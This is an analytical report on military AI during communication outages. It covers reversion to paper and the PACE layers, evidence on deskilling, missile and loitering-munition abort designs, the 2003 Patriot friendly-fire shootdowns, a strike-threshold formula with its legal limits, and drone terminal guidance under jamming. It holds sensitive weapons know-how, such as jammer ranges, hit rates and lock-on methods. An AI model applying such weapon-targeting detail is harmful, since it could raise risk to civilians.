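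Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal, and much better models have appeared since. But better models could make the problem worse, because people check a tool less carefully when it is nearly always right. A cut-off agent should therefore begin each draft with the age of its data and a list of what it could not check. The officer could also write down a rough answer before reading the draft.

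When the link returns, the agent should not get its permissions back at once. In *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture*, the system first uploads a record of what it did, so that people can review any departures from the plan and check that nobody has tampered with the model. For a supply agent, the staff would also have to enter the decisions they made on paper during the outage. Otherwise the agent might reorder fuel that had already arrived the night before in response to a handwritten request.

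### Going back to people and paper

Manual reversion still depends on communication, since a staff with paper maps needs reports to mark on them. Armed forces usually plan four layers, which they call PACE, for primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. One command post's plan might be:

| Layer | Means | What it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Satellite broadband | Video, maps and requests to AI in a data centre |
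| Alternate | Digital radio | Text and small images |
| Contingency | Long-range voice radio | Short spoken reports |
| Emergency | A courier | Paper or a memory card, hours late |

Like a drone's backup radio links, the layers help only if one jammer cannot block several of them. Both ends also need to change layers at the same time, or one will call on the radio while the other waits for the satellite. A simple rule can solve this, such as having everyone move down one layer after ten minutes without contact.

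Each step down also forces people to write shorter messages. At 150 words a minute, an officer needs four minutes to read a 600-word AI summary over the radio, and nobody else can use the channel during that time. If the listener has to write it down at 25 words a minute, it takes 24 minutes. Soldiers therefore learn fixed formats for voice reports, which state, for example, how many enemies there are, what they are doing, where and when. A 25-word report takes ten seconds to say and a minute to write down.

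Paper maps have to be ready before the outage. If a clerk copies unit positions from the screen every hour, infantry walking at 4 kilometres per hour may be up to 4 kilometres from their marked positions when the screen fails, and vehicles travelling at 30 kilometres per hour may be up to 30 kilometres away. Copying every ten minutes would cut those errors to a sixth, but would take up much of someone's day. Staff may be tempted to stop copying once the screens have worked for months.

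The best-documented recent case of a return to manual work resulted from a policy decision, not jamming. In early 2026, the Pentagon declared the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk and began removing its model, Claude, from classified networks. In March, *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (Air Force Times, 2026) reported that some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel. One official called the change wasteful. Another said that software developers were frustrated at losing Claude's coding tool, but that they should not have relied on a single tool.

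Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported that replacing a model on a classified network takes minutes, while retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. The Pentagon allowed six months for the change. It was nearly ready to finish on 11 September, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Conditions were easy, because the staff had notice, electricity, working computers and no enemy interfering. A command post under jamming could lose both its AI and its spreadsheets in a second.

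Older software is also disappearing as a fallback. The Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to analyse data and find targets, has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems, according to a Pentagon AI chief quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Fewer systems are cheaper to run and easier to learn. But if Maven fails, staff can't go back to a program the military has switched off, so they may have to go straight to paper.

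### Do people lose the skills they need?

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as machines do more, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies this to AI agents and adds that new users may never learn the skill. A captain who planned supply convoys by hand for ten years may get rusty, but a lieutenant who has only ever approved an agent's plans has no manual planning experience to fall back on.

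The most discussed evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025). The doctors used a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced AI that marked possible growths on the screen. It switched on or off automatically by date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

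In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI (145 of 648), a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Critics have pointed out that this was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised experiment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists seasonal changes and differences between the patients as other possible explanations. The second group was slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but had more men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

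*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, and that the number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly. The second objection is weaker than it sounds, because the number fell by about 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is nearly the same proportion as in the main result. The drop was not statistically significant because the number varied too much between patients. The figures for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, support the critics better, since they barely differed, at 0.062 and 0.063 per examination.

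A newer trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The Norwegian trial used a slightly different measure, the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres:

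| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's performance changed significantly between the first and last periods. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors performed about as well after using the AI as before, so they had neither lost skill nor kept the benefit. The experienced doctors had gained nothing from the AI, so they had little reason to depend on it. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period, which makes their results less certain.

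Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain why the studies differ. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up, so any loss of skill may fade once people get used to working without AI again. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to a command post, where people use AI every day until it suddenly stops. Their performance would be worst in the first hours of an outage, which may also be when the enemy attacks.

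These findings apply best to analysts who search drone video for vehicles, because they also look for small objects on a screen. They apply much less to writing orders or planning supplies, which involve more kinds of skill and more people. The Polish doctors had practised medicine for an average of nearly 28 years. Military staff change jobs often, and many will have far less experience, so their skills could decline more, though nobody has measured this.

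Studies of language models give the worry some support. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD review, which reports that people in several studies did better with generative AI but no better, and sometimes worse, after losing access to it. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, extends the argument to intelligence analysts and Pentagon staff, but it relies partly on the Polish study, so it is not independent evidence.

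There is little direct military evidence. Seck's *Is GPS reliance making troops less observant?* (2026) reported in June on a planned year-long, $200,000 study at the University of Texas at Arlington, with Defense Department funding. The study will use virtual reality to compare what people notice and remember with and without navigation aids, but it concerns navigation, not staff work. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon was trying to keep its AI users sharp, or even monitoring how AI affected them. A former senior official told Defense One that the hurry to deploy the tools might explain this.

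### Practising with the AI switched off

Armed forces have long known that they need to practise for outages. In *Military must train to fight when communications break down*, Losey (2023) quoted the analyst Andrew Metrick of the Center for a New American Security, who said it was "a given" that communications would fail in places. In *US Army must hone basics of maps, compasses amid tech frenzy*, Sampson (December 2026) reported that the US Army was putting new emphasis on basic skills in case soldiers lose GPS and radio.

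A useful drill starts without warning, on a busy day, and lasts long enough for the stored data to become misleading. Staff who know the date will print fresh maps that morning. A 20-minute drill mostly tests whether people can find the paper, while a 12-hour one also tests whether the night shift can use it. Staff should also practise reconnecting, when they have to combine the paper records with the queue.

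The Polish study suggests that practice alone may not be enough. After the AI arrived, the doctors still did 47% of the analyzed examinations without it, far more practice than any headquarters would get from drills, yet their detection rate appears to have fallen. They may have lacked feedback, since a doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out that day. A headquarters could provide feedback by running the AI during a drill but hiding its output from the staff. Afterwards, the analysts could compare the vehicles they found with those the AI found and check the differences against the video. Repeating these drills over a year would also show whether the staff was losing its skills.

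## Is holding fire always the safe default?

Nobody can undo a strike, whereas a headquarters can correct a bad fuel delivery plan the next day. This is the main reason for a weapon to hold fire when it loses its link, its position or a clear view of the target. The argument is strong for missiles and attack drones but weaker for air defence, where holding fire can also lead to deaths.

### Missiles that give up

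The original version of Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile, finds its target by radar after launch. Nobody can correct it in flight, so its crew has to set limits beforehand. The RAF briefing *Brimstone* (Mulholland, 2006) lists three of these limits: the distances at which the missile starts searching, stops searching and destroys itself.

Suppose friendly troops are two kilometres ahead and an enemy column is six kilometres ahead. The crew could set the missile to start searching at five kilometres and stop at seven, so it would fly over the friendly troops with its search switched off. They could also set it to destroy itself at eight kilometres if it found no armoured vehicle. Army Technology describes the same protection for friendly forces, and adds that the missile can reject any target outside a set area.

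These limits control where the missile attacks better than what it attacks. According to Army Technology, the radar can distinguish armoured vehicles from houses and cars, but a friendly tank that drove into the search zone might look much like an enemy one. In RAF trials in 2005, 21 of 22 missiles hit their targets, but that hit rate doesn't measure how reliably a missile aborts when there is no valid target. In 2008, the RAF urgently asked for a second, laser-guided mode so that a person could direct the missile and reduce the risk to civilians. This suggests the RAF did not consider preset limits enough for the wars it was then fighting.

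Storm Shadow, a British-French cruise missile for fixed targets such as bunkers and bridges, has a more demanding test. As the missile approaches, an infrared camera compares the target with a stored picture, according to the maker's datasheet, *Storm Shadow* (2019). Defense Update's *Storm Shadow / SCALP EG Cruise Missile* reports that if the comparison fails on a mission with a high risk to civilians, the missile flies to a crash site that planners chose in advance. UK Defence Journal's *The use of Storm Shadow missiles by Ukraine* also describes a crash point. Defense Update and UK Defence Journal are trade publications, so the crash site is less certain than the picture matching, which the maker describes.

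If Defense Update is right, planners choose for each mission whether the missile aborts its attack. They could presumably let it strike a bunker in an empty desert using navigation alone.

A crash site also needs a wide margin, because Storm Shadow weighs 1,300 kilograms and may be off course when it aborts its attack. If the camera failed to find the target because the missile was two kilometres off course, the missile could miss the crash site by the same distance. Destroying the missile in the air avoids this problem but scatters debris over whatever is below.

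### Calling off an attack

A loitering munition is a drone that carries a built-in warhead and can circle over an area before diving into a target. Many models let the operator call off the attack, which is known as a wave-off. According to the maker's description of the Switchblade 600 in ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020), an operator who sees non-combatants near the target can abort, keep the munition in the air and attack the same target or another one later. The U.S. Army's *Army develops critical components for Lethal Miniature Aerial Missile System* describes a wave-off with the same purpose in a smaller munition.

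A wave-off is better than diverting the munition to a crash site because it saves the weapon for another try, but it requires an operator who can see the target and send the munition a command. If the operator takes a second and a half to react and the link adds half a second, the operator has to notice a child near the target at least two seconds before the munition's last chance to turn away. If an enemy jams the link, the operator cannot call off the attack.

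IAI's *HAROP* (2025), a brochure for an Israeli loitering munition, advertises both an abort function and immunity to satellite navigation jamming. That immunity does not protect the abort function, because the munition can navigate accurately even when its operator cannot reach it.

The most important choice in a fallback is therefore what the munition does when it receives no signal. In one design, the operator approves the attack once and the munition continues unless it receives an order to stop. In the other, the operator's equipment keeps sending permission during the attack, and the munition breaks off if the permission stops. The second design works like the US bombers of 1958, which turned for home unless they received a "go" word. This design makes a lost link safe for bystanders, but it also lets a jammer protect the target.

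In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) examined public information on 24 types of loitering munition. Manufacturers advertise that, for most of them, an operator approves each strike, monitors it over a two-way link and can abort it. Bode and Watts argue that this control may be "more nominal than meaningful" when sensors and software do much of the target finding. They favour a binding treaty on such weapons, and they acknowledge that public sources reveal little about how operators exercise control in practice. Their doubt is still reasonable, because an operator with a poor picture and three seconds to decide can abort a strike but has little basis for judging whether to do so.

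### What the law requires in case of doubt

The main treaty rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which states adopted in 1977. The University of Minnesota Human Rights Library publishes the text. Three of its articles bear directly on a weapon that is unsure of its target:

- Article 50 requires attackers who are in doubt about whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one.
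- Article 52 covers objects that normally have a civilian use, such as houses, schools and places of worship. In case of doubt, attackers must presume that the enemy is not using them for military action.
- Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

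Some states, including the United States, Israel, India and Turkey, never joined the Protocol. Customary law, which grows out of what states do and accept as binding, still applies to them, but they may disagree about what it contains. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of commentaries from the US military academy at West Point, traces how the American position changed. In its 2015 law of war manual, the Pentagon asserted that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status and warned that such a presumption could encourage fighters to hide among civilians.

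The 2023 edition reversed this. As quoted in the Lieber Institute series, it says commanders "must presume" that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives, even if some doubt remains. Another article in the series argues that a rule against attacking when any doubt remains would contradict what states have long done. It describes the American test as one of good faith, the available information and feasible precautions. The Department of Defense stressed that the new text still lets commanders act "at the speed of relevance".

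The American presumption should carry more weight when a machine's sensors are failing, because the machine has less information to overcome it. A drone that can detect only a warm shape in the fog has little reason to treat it as a soldier.

Article 57 is harder to apply to a machine that is out of contact, because a person has to notice a problem and be able to act on it. Storm Shadow takes about 17 minutes to fly 250 kilometres at 250 metres per second, and UK Defence Journal reports that nobody can redirect it after launch. That does not make it unlawful, and the same is true of an artillery shell. But the people who launch it have to do all their checking beforehand, and they should choose targets whose status is unlikely to change in 17 minutes. Likewise, a commander who expects jamming should not count on a wave-off when deciding whether an attack is safe enough to begin.

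The attitude of senior leaders also matters because they decide how much doubt their forces will tolerate. Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026) reports on a memo by Brad Cooper, the admiral in charge of US forces in the Middle East. It also mentions that Pentagon head Pete Hegseth had promised "no stupid rules of engagement" in the war with Iran. Rules of engagement are a force's own orders about when it may fire. A confidence limit in a weapon's software is another such rule, which a commander under pressure could lower in seconds.

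The rules on doubt protect civilians, and none of the three articles is about friendly aircraft. An air defence crew that is unsure whether a jet is friendly therefore has to rely on its rules of engagement and equipment.

### How sure is sure enough?

A simple calculation shows when holding fire is the better default. Let p be the probability that the target is valid, W the cost of a wrong strike and M the cost of missing a valid target. A strike is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × W. Holding fire is a mistake only if the target was valid, so its expected cost is p × M. Striking is better when:

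(1 − p) × W < p × M

Adding p × W to both sides gives W < p × (W + M). The weapon should therefore strike only when:

p > W / (W + M)

Only the ratio between the two costs matters. With invented costs, the thresholds are:

| Possible target | W | M | Strike only above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply truck that the attacker can find again tomorrow | 50 | 1 | 98% |
| Rocket launcher that will soon fire and move | 50 | 20 | 71% |
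| Aircraft that may be about to bomb a base | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Missile that may be heading for the air defence crew | 50 | 200 | 20% |

Holding fire is the right default for the truck. For the missile, by the same formula, firing is the better choice even if the target is probably not a missile. Attack drones and air defence batteries therefore need different defaults, even if their sensors are equally good.

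The result depends on an accurate estimate of p, and classifiers are often overconfident when their sensors are degraded. Suppose a classifier assigns the truck a probability of 98% but is right only 90% of the time in fog. Each strike then has an expected loss of 5, compared with 0.9 for holding fire. By following its threshold, the drone would choose the option with more than five times the expected loss.

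Often there is a third option, which is to wait for better information. Suppose a short wait would settle whether the target is valid, but with probability q the attacker would lose the chance to strike. The expected cost of waiting is then p × q × M. An immediate strike is better than waiting only when:

p > W / (W + q × M)

If the rocket launcher has a 25% chance of escaping while the drone waits, the certainty needed to justify an immediate strike rises from 71% to 91%. At 80% certainty, the expected loss is 10 for striking at once, 16 for giving up and 4 for waiting. A drone that compared only striking and giving up would strike, even though waiting is much better.

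The effect is even larger for the missile. If waiting a few seconds adds a 5% chance that the interception fails, the threshold rises from 20% to 83%. It falls back to 20% at the last moment when an interceptor can still reach the missile. A crew that is 60% sure should therefore keep checking while it has time, and fire at the last moment if it is still 60% sure.

Treating holding fire as the safe default assumes that waiting brings new information. A drone that circles in the same fog with the same camera may only repeat its first mistake, and one that waits for a jammed link may run out of battery before it receives anything.

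### Why the law is not a sum

The formula can approve attacks that the law forbids. If a planner who wants to kill an enemy commander sets M at 450 and leaves W at 50, the threshold is 10%, so the formula would allow a strike on someone with a 90% chance of being the wrong person. If that person is a civilian, the rules on doubt forbid the attack, however important the commander is. Under the law, attackers weigh military advantage against civilian harm only after establishing that the target is military. The formula combines these two steps, so a valuable enough target can outweigh any amount of doubt.

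The formula also takes p as given, but Article 57 requires attackers to do what they feasibly can to improve it. A planner who strikes at 99% certainty when they could have sent a second drone to look may have broken the law even though they met the threshold.

Setting the formula's weights is also a moral decision, because someone has to decide how many missed trucks are as bad as one dead family. The software then applies that decision without displaying it. Designers can reasonably use the formula to choose a default or to add a limit stricter than the law requires, but they cannot use it to decide whether an attack is lawful. The formula also doesn't justify holding fire in every case, and the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons does not call for minimising failures by never engaging.

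### The Tornado, March 2003

Patriot is a US air defence system that can shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if a person authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. As it began its descent, a nearby Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The battery crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. They queried the aircraft through IFF, the electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft, and got no reply. They fired, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

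The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry, which had access to the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from both countries. The inquiry found that several separate weaknesses had made the battery more likely to fire.

Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay at another battery nearby and did not receive the full picture of the aircraft around it. The RAF board thought that a crew with that picture would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without an IFF reply. The battery's main job was to protect ground troops from missiles, but it kept its permission to fire in self-defence even though it was isolated and lacked most of the information it needed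 to decide whether to fire.

The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that gave no warning in the cockpit. Ground staff had found the encrypted mode working before take-off, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight. Procedures existed for aircraft with broken IFF, but a crew could use them only if they knew about the fault. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* relayed early reports that the Tornado had missed the zone set aside for friendly aircraft. The RAF board found that the aircraft had followed the published speeds and heights, but that whoever set them had not properly considered where the Patriot batteries were.

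The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought the battery's poor communications might have made the codes harder to obtain. It counted their absence as a contributing factor, although the codes would not have saved this aircraft if the power failure disabled the Tornado's whole IFF system.

An IFF reply is fairly strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder is silent too. Yet the Patriot computer used the lack of a reply as one of its signs of a hostile missile. The other signs were so broad that a jet descending towards its own base matched them, because the designers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of those Iraq was known to have.

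The crew's training made them less likely to question the computer. According to the board, the army taught Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and gave them little practice at spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. In terms of the calculation, the crew had learned from the rules that missing a real missile would do great harm and from their training that the computer was nearly always right, but nobody had taught them the value of waiting.

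The RAF inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootdowns for the army but mentions the figure only in passing, so the inquiry's figure is probably more reliable. A minute is long enough for a crew to ask another unit about a track if it has a good link to one.

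The American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This is consistent with the British findings, because the RAF board listed those same rules among the causes, and a crew could make a fatal mistake by following a bad default.

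### Why rare mistakes were likely

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance in the war and found that the encrypted form of IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Patriot's operation was largely automatic, which suited a heavy missile attack. But over 30 days, Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile.

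At that ratio, even a very accurate computer produces many false alarms. Suppose it recognises all nine real missiles but occasionally mistakes a friendly flight for one:

| Friendly flights mistaken for missiles | False alarms in 41,000 flights | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 4 | 69% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Fewer than 1 | 96% |

A computer that correctly identified 99.9% of friendly flights would therefore still be wrong in about four out of five alarms. In practice, many batteries saw each flight many times, so there were more chances for a mistake than the table includes. The Defense Science Board estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft.

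The actual record was better than the first row. According to Hawley, US Patriots fired in 11 engagements, nine against real ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. None of the 11 involved a real anti-radiation missile, and the only time a US crew fired at a target identified as one, it was a Tornado. One case is too few to calculate a rate, but it supports the RAF board's view that the computer's criteria should have matched the threat from Iraq.

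The army had reason to expect this. Hawley found that earlier operational tests had shown Patriot's computer misclassifying aircraft and missiles, and that neither software upgrades nor training had fully fixed the problem. The army also put inexperienced people in important crew positions and trained them mainly through routine drills. The army's inquiry, which Hawley quotes, concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with so little training.

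The crew was isolated from the people who could have corrected the computer, and their training discouraged them from correcting it themselves. Hawley later made the more general point that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever the official procedure.

### The F/A-18, April 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before a Patriot fired, so they adopted a hold-fire default that seemed sensible. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, Center for a New American Security, 2017) describes how batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone switched a launcher to ready.

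On 2 April, electromagnetic interference caused the system to display a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer wanted only to prepare to fire, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. Once a launcher was ready, nothing else prevented the system from firing, and it fired immediately.

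The interceptor had its own radar seeker for the last part of its flight. There was no missile in the air, and the seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The interceptor destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot.

The standby setting failed because the switch that prepared the launchers was also the only thing stopping them from firing. It would have been safer to require separate actions to prepare a launcher and to authorise the shot, as semi-automatic mode does. The same danger exists on any armed drone whose weapon lock is also its power-saving mode, because an operator who wakes the weapon to check it may also release it.

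In a third incident that spring, Government Executive reported, a crew had taken cover and left its Patriot running automatically when its radar mistook a US F-16 for an enemy. According to the Defense Science Board, the pilot took the battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. A battery that aims at friendly aircraft can therefore endanger its own crew even if it never launches.

### The price of holding fire

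After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the US Air Force, which controlled the batteries' fire, barred them from shooting without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that there is often too little time to get such approval before a ballistic missile arrives, so the order in effect took Patriot "out of the fight". No more ballistic missiles came, and Patriot did not fire again in that campaign.

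Hawley calls this lucky. Patriots had engaged nine missiles earlier, and the Defense Science Board reported that none of them caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. It judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful. Under the later rule, some missiles like these could have reached their targets while a crew waited for permission. The rule prevented further friendly fire, but it did no harm only because Iraq had stopped firing ballistic missiles. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

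Better identification reduces the need to choose between these two errors. The senior RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended testing every aircraft's IFF after take-off and adding a cockpit warning to the Tornado for every type of IFF failure. With both, the Tornado's crew would probably have known to use the procedures for a broken transponder. The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the encrypted IFF, giving operators more control and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. A corridor still works when a battery's radio and an aircraft's IFF have both failed, because the battery's crew can recognise a friendly aircraft by where it flies. But an enemy who discovers the corridor can use it too.

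An army "lessons learned" briefing obtained by Government Executive recommended that batteries not operate alone. This is good advice when the equipment is late, as it was in Kuwait. It is much harder to follow when an enemy is jamming the links, which is when a battery is most likely to be alone.

An isolated battery could also lose its firing permissions in steps. It might keep its authority to shoot at ballistic missiles, which leave little time to respond, but need a second source of identification before firing at anything that could be an aircraft. If an anti-radiation missile seemed to be attacking, the crew could switch off the radar instead of firing, since the missile homes in on the radar's signal. However, some newer missiles can store the location of the signal's source, and the battery cannot protect anyone while its radar is off.

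This rule might well have saved the Tornado, but it would not have saved the F/A-18, which the computer reported as a ballistic missile, the one kind of target the crew could still engage alone. To catch that error, the battery would also need to check the track against another radar before firing, and a battery that has lost its links may not have access to one.

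## Why do forces keep autonomy running under jamming?

When an attack drone holds fire, the only harm to its own side is usually a missed target, but a force that fights mainly with drones can't accept a miss every time the enemy switches on a jammer. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in June that drones account for over 90% of enemy losses, as Oliynyk (2026) reported in *Ukrainian drones have struck over 800,000 Russian assets in 2026 so far*. Fedorov has reason to give a high figure, but CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from mid-2026, also estimates that drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides.

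Many of these are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters whose pilots wear goggles showing the view from the drone's camera. The pilot steers the drone into the target, where its explosive charge goes off. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, flew them in Ukraine for six months and kept statistics. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025), he reports that 31% of his team's sorties failed because of enemy jamming, and another 3% because of Ukrainian jammers that nobody had warned the team about.

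Drones often lose their link to the pilot just before impact. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study based on dozens of interviews, describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 metres. Hills and buildings also block the signal as a drone descends. A drone flying at 20 metres per second takes about 12 seconds to cross the last 250 metres, and the pilot may have no control throughout that time.

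### How terminal guidance works

Terminal guidance hands those last seconds to a computer on the drone. In a typical attack:

1. The pilot flies the drone by radio and finds a target on the video.
2. The pilot places a cursor over the target and flips a switch, known as pixel lock.
3. The software finds the same object in each new video frame and steers towards it.
4. If the link drops, the drone carries on. If the link holds, the pilot can still take back control.

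The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack on a warehouse in the occupied village of Borysivka, where a Ukrainian team suspected that Russian drone pilots were hiding. Jammers had stopped two ordinary drones. The third was a Bumblebee, from a venture led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Its pilot chose a building, locked on and let go of the controls. The drone lost its signal on the way down but still hit the wall. Nobody could tell whether it had hurt any soldiers.

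The newspaper also watched a test by NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company that makes a guidance module called Underdog. An unarmed drone locked onto a moving car and dived at it repeatedly, and the pilot took over at the last moment each time. So a pilot can still override pixel lock as long as the link works. But the test was easy, with one car in daylight and no trees or other traffic in the way.

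Some drones also have a more limited mode for crossing a jammed area. CSIS describes a system called VGI-9 whose "cruise control" holds height, speed and direction until the drone leaves the area. The pilot, whose link is working again, then looks for a target. This fallback continues the flight but not an attack, so it avoids most of the objections to terminal guidance, though it doesn't help if the jammer is next to the target.

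### Following a chosen target or picking a new one

A drone that follows an object its pilot marked is very different from one that looks for something to attack. Several systems fall in between:

| What the software does | Who chooses the target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a marked object | The pilot | Underdog |
| Moves a rough mark onto a vehicle it recognises | The pilot, with a correction by the software | A system used by Ukraine's 58th Brigade |
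| Looks for a type of object in a planned area | People choose the type and the area, and the software picks the object | X-Drone's software for attacking oil tanks |
| Searches, selects and attacks | The software | A Russian drone reported in May 2025 |

*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) describes the 58th Brigade's system. A pilot with the call sign Mex said the software had been trained on cars, motorcycles and so on. If Mex marks a point when the drone is two or three kilometres from a car, the software moves the mark onto the car. This helps when a pilot's hand slips or the picture is poor. But if a truck and an ambulance are both close to the mark, the software may move it onto the ambulance, and under jamming the pilot would never know.

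Ukraine says a human must make any decision to strike. Bumblebee and Underdog follow this rule, since a person has to mark the target first. Public reports are less clear about the Hornet, a longer-range drone from the same venture as the Bumblebee. In *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, Rozouvan (2026) cites a defence source who said Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, mostly with AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet can detect, track and attack targets autonomously, but the report does not specify how often a person chose the target.

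The Russian drone is the clearest reported case of a weapon that picks its own targets. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), it navigates by comparing the ground with stored images and strikes the targets it selects without an operator's approval. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day in test groups of two to six. The account of the swarm came from a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert. It is better evidence of the drone's hardware, such as its camera and video processor, than of how the drone makes decisions, which is hard to establish from outside.

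### How much does it raise the hit rate?

The published hit rates come from very different sources:

| Source | Without terminal guidance | With it | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% | Ukrainian military organisations and companies |
| CSIS, FPV drones only | 10–15%, or 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | Not given | Front-line operators |
| Jajcay | 43% | Not given | A pilot's own records |
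| Bumblebee sales pamphlet | Not given | Over 70% | The maker |
| Ukrainian developers | Not given | 80% | The makers |

The pamphlet's figure appears in a longer copy of the New York Times article. The developers' figure comes from Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), a summary of an article by the technology writer David Hambling. In the same piece, the commander of a National Guard drone unit, identified only as Michael, disputes that the software beats people, saying that a skilled pilot with good equipment could also reach 80% and that the unit's own tests of the software were "quite inconclusive". The software could lock on only when the target stood out clearly from the background, which was especially hard in summer.

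CSIS says that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. That fits a rise in the success rate from 20% to between 70% and 80%. Reaching the same range from 10% would be at least a sevenfold increase, while reaching it from Jajcay's 43% would be less than a doubling.

Jajcay's records also allow a rough estimate of how much defeating jammers alone could help. Of every 100 sorties, enemy jamming stopped 31 and 43 hit the target, so the hit rate among the other 69 was 62%. If the jammed drones had done as well as the rest, the team's overall hit rate would have risen from 43% to 62%. Also removing Ukrainian jamming and other drones' radio interference would have raised it to about 68%. To reach 80%, the software would also have to fly better than the pilots or attack easier targets.

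The hit rate also depends on what counts as a hit. Jajcay counted a hit only if the charge exploded, and in about another 10% of sorties the drone reached the target but the charge failed. A maker who counts every impact would get a higher figure from the same flights.

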